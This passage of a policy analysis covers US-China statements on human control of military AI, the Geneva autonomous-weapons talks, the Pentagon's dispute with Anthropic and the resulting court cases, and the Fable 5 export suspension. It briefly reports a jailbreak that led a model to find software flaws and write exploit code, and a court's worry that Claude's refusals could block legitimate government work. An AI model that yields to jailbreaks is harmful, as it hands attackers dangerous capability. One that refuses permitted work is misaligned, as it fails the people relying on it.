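The armed forces of both countries have reasons to prefer a loose standard. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its opponents. He supports the idea of human control but thinks wartime commanders will come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people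 must make.

American law could give the understanding some legal force in the United States. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human responsibility and judgement as the US military adopts AI. Congress has passed neither, and a US law wouldn't bind China.

### How 128 parties settled on a verb

While Trump and Xi were meeting, diplomats in Geneva were discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without direct human control. They were attending a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and lasers. The treaty's 128 parties had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

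Most governments wanted to start negotiating rules. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for this in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the five votes against it came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

A year earlier the same committee had passed a milder text, which asked the parties in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives that vote as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted the text by 164 to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). When the committee took up the stronger text, the majority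 there had grown by seven, but the number of opponents had not fallen.

Before the Geneva conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties formally negotiate a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

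The resolution passed easily in the First Committee, where its five opponents were 3% of the states that voted yes or no. In Geneva, the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single opponent could have stopped the seven states' proposal.

The talks ran through the night and ended early on 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties replaced the word "negotiate" in the mandate because some delegations had objected to it. The new word is "develop" in Yeni Şafak's report and "elaborate" in WAMC's. A group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument. Anews reports that the group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

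This was a small step forward. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the parties had only sent the subject back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The Swiss delegation complained then that some countries were abusing the consensus rule to block changes. In 2026 the experts were at least told to produce something, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on the call that 163 states had made in October.

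The supporters of a treaty also had a veto. Brazil or Austria could have blocked the weaker mandate, but the conference would then have produced no mandate, which suited the treaty's opponents better than its supporters. States that already have advanced weapons can keep developing them while the talks go on. They are the stronger side by Fearon's definition, because they lose less if there is no agreement.

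The parties were also under little pressure to settle. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, but he could not make states meet it, and he leaves office at the end of the year. The parties can extend the new deadline of 2028 whenever they all agree to, so it is as weak as the self-imposed deadlines in Fearon's Kennedy Round example.

The consensus rule also makes it harder to hold opponents responsible. The Assembly's record lists the nine states that voted against the resolution on nuclear command. A conference that decides by consensus produces no such list, so outsiders depend on journalists, campaigners and diplomats willing to talk to learn which states objected and to what.

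In return, the rule offers the consent of powerful states. The United States and Russia voted against the October resolution but accepted the Geneva mandate, so their experts may help to write rules that their armies could follow. They still would not have to join, because states accept each of the convention's protocols separately. A government could therefore spend two years weakening a protocol and then stay out of it. Blum warned of the same problem with the International Criminal Court.

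Supporters could negotiate outside the convention. In 1997, after work inside it had only restricted anti-personnel mines, a large group of states concluded a separate treaty banning them. Campaigners at the 2021 conference wanted willing states to do the same for autonomous weapons and then put pressure on the rest. More than 160 states joined the mine ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave because they feared an invasion. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract many states quickly, but not those three.

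A treaty outside the convention would at least give more states a say. At least 35 of the 163 states that voted for the October resolution do not belong to the convention, so they have no vote in Geneva.

### The four results side by side

| | Lima, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Shenzhen, 2026 | Geneva, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six months after the first US-China talks on AI | Less than four weeks from the committee vote to adoption | Bessent announced it a day after the presidents met | More than ten years of talks, with two more to come |
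| Precision | One clear sentence, on the decision to use nuclear weapons only | Covers the whole command system, but leaves "control" undefined | Unclear whether it covers any decision or only major operations | A task and a date, with no rule on weapons yet |
| Binding force | Political commitment by both governments | None; a recommendation | At most a political commitment, which only Washington has described | Commits the parties to talks; legal force of the result left open |
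| Verification | None | None; states may report voluntarily | None | None so far |
| States covered | 2 | Addressed to all UN members; 118 voted for it, none nuclear-armed | 2 | 128 |

The row on speed makes the two-party channel look better than it is. The presidents acted quickly partly because they did not address the hard questions. The experts in Geneva have to decide which weapons international law already forbids and which it only limits, and Bessent did not address that question in his remarks. A fair comparison would be between the Geneva talks and a US-China agreement that defined a major military action, but no such agreement exists. The General Assembly also acted quickly on nuclear weapons, because it needed only a majority to adopt the resolution.

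None of the four results includes verification. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether the software in a command bunker recommends a strike or orders one. A software update could remove the human step without visibly changing the weapon. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding.

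The lack of verification matters less for nuclear weapons. Leaders generally want to decide for themselves whether to use them, so they have little to gain by secretly giving that decision to a machine. The main exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case in the 1980s. By most accounts, it could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if it lost contact with Moscow, so a human still gave the final order. A government that replaced those officers with software would break the Lima promise, and other governments might not find out in time.

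Cheating on an agreement to keep humans in control of weapons would bring an ordinary military advantage. If the enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, the drone can still attack only if it doesn't need permission for each strike. Each side would therefore be tempted to remove the requirement for human approval and would suspect the other of having done so. The enforcement condition in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is hard to meet here because neither side could be confident of detecting a breach.

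### Taking the nuclear promise beyond two countries

Just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar who wants chips kept out of the AI talks, proposed building on the Lima statement, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Under his proposal, more nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, would make the commitment, and governments would bring it into the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. Washington and Beijing would also work out detailed methods for assessing risks and keeping control. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so he wants the two governments to agree on red lines instead.

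The first enlargement would be fairly easy for Britain and France, two of the three countries he names. Both have already affirmed human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear weapons. Their wording is wider than the Lima sentence because it also covers the information on which a leader acts, so they could sign up to that sentence as it stands without changing their conduct.

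Russia's signature would add far more. Russia and the United States own close to nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and a promise between the United States and China leaves out Russia's arsenal, the largest. Russia opposed resolution 80/23, arguing that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. This may have been an excuse, but Sun's proposal would test that by having the nuclear powers do what Russia asked for. Trump, Xi and Putin also held a three-way meeting during the Shenzhen summit, so such a conversation is possible, though Bessent attributed the understanding on military AI only to Trump and Xi.

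The countries on Sun's list, together with the United States and China, would form a minilateral group of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, leaving out four other nuclear-armed states. India has independently moved closer to committing to human control. In October 2026 its delegate told the First Committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). Pakistan might follow if India were already bound. Israel would struggle to make such a commitment because it does not admit to having nuclear weapons. North Korea voted against the Assembly's text.

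Sun's other direction, more detailed controls, would do more to address the false alarm described earlier. The governments could agree, for example, that no warning from an AI system reaches a leader until officers have confirmed it with a separate sensor that doesn't use the same software. They could also require that officers see the original data along with the machine's conclusion. Each government would benefit from such rules even if the other ignored them, so the rules suit the parallel approach that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend for the wider AI talks.

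Secrecy is the main obstacle. To show that it had implemented the rules, a government would have to reveal how its command system works, and an enemy could use that knowledge to disable the system. Two-party talks offer more privacy than the General Assembly. The nuclear powers might therefore work out the technical rules in small groups and give the United Nations only the general principle, which the Assembly has in effect already written.

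### How much the great-power statements matter

An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to bring other countries into an effective system for governing AI. The record on nuclear weapons gives this some support. The General Assembly used the Lima statement as a model for its resolution a year later, much as the G20 took up the 2015 promise on cyber theft. None of the 118 states that voted for the resolution has nuclear weapons to put under human control, while China and the United States have thousands between them.

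A promise a government makes willingly is also more likely to affect its conduct than a demand it voted against. Trump's administration may even have extended the principle that Biden and Xi agreed on, although it rejects much else that Biden did. If Bessent's account is right, the principle survived a change of president, unlike the 2024 Geneva channel.

The opposing case is that these statements settle nothing that a treaty would have to settle. Neither specifies what a human must know, or how much time they must have, for their approval to count as control. After Shenzhen there isn't even an agreed sentence to interpret. If an autonomous Chinese drone sank a Philippine ship in 2028, the Philippines could not show that China had broken a promise, and the United States could cite only Bessent's television interview.

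Two-party statements also cover much less of the danger from autonomous weapons than from nuclear ones. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but many can build or buy armed drones. Khaama Press, again citing Reuters, mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The United States and China are not the main combatants in Ukraine or Sudan, so even if both kept the Shenzhen understanding perfectly, it would not restrain the armies fighting there. It would cover drones sold to other countries only if the two governments attached conditions to the sales.

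Great powers may also use their understandings with each other as a reason to avoid a treaty. This is unlikely to have happened in Geneva in 2026, because Bessent gave his interview on the last scheduled day of the conference, and Washington had preferred non-binding texts since at least 2021. The risk is greater over the next two years, because an American delegate asked to accept a binding rule can now reply that the two leading military powers already agree on human control.

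On nuclear weapons, the case for the great-power statement is stronger. Few states have to comply, each has its own reasons to do so, and Sun's proposal offers a plausible way to reach the others. On autonomous weapons, the Geneva process is slow and may produce a weak result, but its negotiators are trying to write the definitions that Trump and Xi left out, and it includes more of the countries that will use the weapons or be attacked with them. Washington and Beijing could help the process without giving up much by submitting their own understanding in writing as a draft article, which would also show whether they agree on what it says.

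## The Pentagon and Anthropic

Nine months before Trump and Xi discussed human control of weapons in Shenzhen, the Pentagon was arguing about it with Anthropic. The company sold the military its AI model, Claude, on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The talks failed in February 2026, and the courts were still considering the government's punishment of the company in late November.

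### From contract talks to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The military terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce those exclusions or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

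In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded drafts by email from December until early March. On 9 January, Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After that, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a general policy, and other suppliers could have asked for the same.

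On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported 5:01). Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He added that the government had never applied the supply-chain label to an American company.

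The Pentagon sent its "best and final offer" on the night of 25 February, according to a CBS report cited by Common Dreams. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new draft made almost no progress and that its legal wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. The next day, Amodei publicly refused to sign. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported.

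At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

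### What each side stood to lose

If the two sides had simply parted, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million but kept its commercial business intact. The Pentagon would have lost a model with what Hegseth called "exquisite capabilities" and would have had to replace it in planning and intelligence work. It had other suppliers, though, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

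The threat of exclusion made failing to reach a deal far worse for Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the agreement. Anthropic made this estimate for its own lawsuit and had reason to aim high, but the government submitted no evidence against it. More than 100 corporate customers had already contacted the company with concerns about being associated with it.

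Under the Nash split, a threat like this should have moved the contract towards the Pentagon's terms, but there was no contract. One likely reason is that Anthropic's leaders saw the exclusions as part of the company's purpose. If accepting all lawful uses looked worse to them than losing billions, there were no terms that both sides preferred to having no contract.

Anthropic could also expect the courts to limit the damage. To use invented numbers, if being blacklisted would cost a company $3 billion and the company sees a 60% chance that a judge will block the ban, its expected loss is $1.2 billion. A company that can sue its government is therefore in a better position than its size suggests. Washington and Beijing, by contrast, have no court to turn to if their talks fail.

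A threat also works better if giving in is sure to avert it. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, and Lin concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. That conclusion probably reflects the lawyers' case more than the choice Anthropic faced in February, because Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if it signed.

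Michael's email of 4 March is harder to explain. Lin found it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic. A punishment can still pressure a company to sign if signing will end the punishment. But Hegseth had already announced that his decision was final, which gave Anthropic less reason to make concessions.

### OpenAI's contract

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Three days later, within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. With a rival model on the way, the Pentagon had less to lose if talks with Anthropic failed, and so less reason to compromise.

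But OpenAI also published limits that resembled the ones Anthropic had insisted on. The table compares them, using OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* and the summary in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic | OpenAI's published terms |
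|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful uses | "All lawful purposes", in line with the law, operational needs and established safety protocols |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Excluded by contract | No exclusion that would bind it, by Anthropic's account | Excluded |
| Autonomous weapons | Fully autonomous weapons excluded, for now | No exclusion that would bind it, by Anthropic's account | The model may not direct them |
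| High-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores | Not among its two exclusions | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | Not in dispute | OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software, and the model runs only in the cloud |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". The companies compete, so neither is neutral.

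Which contract protects people better depends on whether the danger is that officials break the rules or that the rules allow too much. Suppose an official buys phone-location records for a whole city and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest. Amodei says the government can already buy such records without a warrant. Anthropic's terms would exclude this as mass surveillance, but Anthropic would never find out. OpenAI's software might detect the request, but the official could reply that the purchase was lawful and that the contract permits all lawful purposes. The two sides would then have to settle what the exclusion means.

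The weapons clause raises a similar problem. The commentator drew337494 objects in *Perfectly Transparent* that OpenAI's contract relies on a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but doesn't forbid them. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directives. OpenAI answers that its safeguards, its cloud-only arrangement and existing law make it impossible to use its models in such weapons. Running only in the cloud keeps the model out of a drone that has lost its radio link. It would not physically stop a connected system from using the model to pick targets, so much depends on OpenAI's software and the staff it keeps involved.

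### Competition as government leverage

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk. The request for equal terms resembles the most-favoured-nation rule in trade, since it would have extended a concession made to one company to all of them. But the request was not binding, and Hegseth still signed the formal designation of Anthropic on 3 March.

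If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two exclusions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own model or use open-weight ones. But each developer gains by signing when the others refuse, which is Olson's free-rider problem among companies. Some employees recognized the developers' shared interest more readily than their employers could act on it. OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

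Publicly punishing one company also affects other companies' negotiations. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the court that no company could promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer that fears the same treatment may drop a safeguard before the Pentagon asks. There would then be no public dispute to alert outsiders to the change.

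This leverage lasts only while the rivals' models are good enough. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a threat a month earlier, had begun to use Mythos. An injunction protected Anthropic by then, but the company also had a model the government wanted and could not readily get elsewhere.

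### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's position is based on the principle that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions, which Amodei accepts. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two exclusions. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer with missiles approaching a ship cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, even if the company would always agree.

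Anthropic claims that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe, just as an engine maker can decline to approve its engine for an aircraft it was never designed to power. Anthropic knows how Claude fails, and Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

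The surveillance exclusion is harder to defend on those grounds. Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability. But its main objection was that the law had not caught up with AI. Many people would agree, yet this is a judgement about what the law should be, and in a democracy Congress normally makes that judgement. Anthropic could reply that Congress has not authorised this kind of surveillance either, and that nobody has to help with everything the law allows.

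Both principles can hold if the government decides what it wants to do and the supplier decides what to sell. Lin made this point in March when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The principles conflict when the government forces a company to supply its product or punishes it for refusing. They would also conflict if one company made the only adequate model, because its refusal would amount to a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, although his remark about the many other vendors suggests it didn't have one.

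### What the contract could settle for people outside it

Even if Anthropic had won on every point, most of the world's population would not have been protected from surveillance. Its exclusion covers only Americans, and Amodei wrote that he supports lawful foreign intelligence work. An analyst who used Claude to compile the movements and contacts of everyone in a district of Ohio would break Anthropic's terms, but one who did the same for a district of Toronto might not. Parnell's assurance also covered only Americans.

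The weapons exclusion would do more for foreigners, because American weapons are mostly aimed abroad. A family living near a target would be safer if no unreliable model chose where to strike. But the exclusion covers only Claude, so the Pentagon can use another supplier's model in the same weapon. Amodei also expects to revisit the exclusion as the technology improves. If a strike goes wrong, the family cannot sue under a contract it did not sign and may never see. A rule for all suppliers, of the kind diplomats in Geneva were discussing, would apply whichever company won the order.

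Allied armed forces may fight beside American systems whose limits they had no part in setting. "Lawful" in a Pentagon contract presumably means lawful for the United States. Britain, for example, belongs to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the United States does not, so a use that the contract allows could be illegal for a British unit in the same operation. The British government would have to ask the US government for separate assurances.

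The punishment could have affected allies more directly than the contract. Hegseth's ban covered any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military. Read literally, that includes a European arms manufacturer that sells to the Pentagon and uses Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Until then, companies had only Hegseth's post to guide them.

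### What the courts added

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
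| Final ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Does a supply-chain risk require bad motives? | Yes | No |
| What the Pentagon may do | Choose another supplier by lawful means | Remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. Michael had written in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether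 to install it.

The appeals court said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but read the 2018 law as applying even to a supplier with good intentions. For the majority, the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal at a critical moment. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin had discounted because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude.

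In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that a contractor that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly is not a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority's reasoning also seems to apply to OpenAI, whose safety software can block requests while the Pentagon is using the model. This gives OpenAI more control over daily use than Anthropic ever had.

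On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request appears to have been still pending at the start of December, with the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own supply chain but unable to enforce the wider ban.

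Private bargaining would probably not have produced that distinction. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, but he had not withdrawn the order by late August. A developer negotiating with the Pentagon now has reason to think it could lose Pentagon work for insisting on limits, but a judge may stop the government from targeting its other business. This threat is smaller than the one Amodei faced in February but more credible, because an appeals court has upheld it.

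The lawsuits also made the negotiations public. The emails, the ultimatum and Michael's memo became part of the court record, whereas a settlement on 27 February might have left outsiders with only two press releases. The appeals court accepted briefs from civil liberties groups, retired officers, technology associations and Catholic theologians, none of whom had taken part in the talks. Their briefs could address only whether the government had treated Anthropic lawfully. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is safe enough to control a weapon or what the Pentagon may do with data about foreigners, and no one likely to be targeted by such a weapon or to have their data used was a party to the cases.

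## The White House and the AI companies over model release and oversight

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its newest models three days after their launch. The two negotiated a settlement in less than three weeks, while Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon ban were in court. In September Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. Both agreements followed an executive order of 2 June in which President Trump favoured cooperation with AI companies over regulation, and neither needed a vote in Congress.

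### The executive order of 2 June

The order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", invites developers to submit their most capable models for a security review before release. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of what the models can do. The government can then have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, who use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

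The 30 days were a compromise. The White House had planned to sign an earlier draft, which allowed up to 90 days, on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials wanted 14 days.

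Developers don't have to take part. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. A new clearinghouse, where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order's duties fall on federal agencies, which must build the tests and prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime.

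*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, suggested that the framework could become a basis for more substantial oversight and advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. In September a coalition was still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress could use it in drafting legislation (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

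### Who suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

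On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to deny Fable 5 and a second model to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

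The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic considered this problem minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code. If so, attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere after Fable was withdrawn. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the company also complained at the time of the directive that the government had described the problem only verbally, and that applying the same standard to every developer would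 stop nearly all new releases.

An unnamed senior administration official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said its conduct had damaged trust (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's tests don't address this complaint, because they cover the danger of the jailbreak rather than how the company behaved when officials raised it. The tests are also Anthropic's own. The company says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

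### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The government did not publish its directive, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department can impose this requirement immediately, without seeking public comment.

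Lawfare found the legal framework at least "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a closer reading in Harvard Law Review, is more sceptical. One of the two provisions the department cited allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country and identified no military-intelligence use.

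It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a French student in Boston who asks Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

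The department could reply that a user can copy a model without seeing its weights. A developer can do this through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer a release.

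The Commerce Department might have had a firmer basis if it had listed model weights as a controlled item. A Biden administration rule would have created that category, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Legion Legaltech challenged the Fable directive in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. There appears to be no ruling, so the government could send another such letter, and the developer receiving it would not know whether a judge would uphold it.

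### What ended the suspension

In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reports, citing Reuters. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

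Anthropic published four broader commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff helping the testers.
- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
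- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The two sides do not appear to have published a signed agreement. Anthropic describes its four commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders can't tell which ones Lutnick required. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Foreign nationals regained access to Fable along with everyone else, and the known fix concerned a jailbreak that Americans could also have used. The government may have singled out foreign nationals mainly because export law was the quickest power available.

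Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms in February, but it settled with Lutnick in 18 days. Lutnick's demands were easier to accept because they called for more testing and stronger safeguards, which fit what the company already wanted. Anthropic also had an immediate reason to settle, since it could not sell its best model to anyone until the dispute was over.

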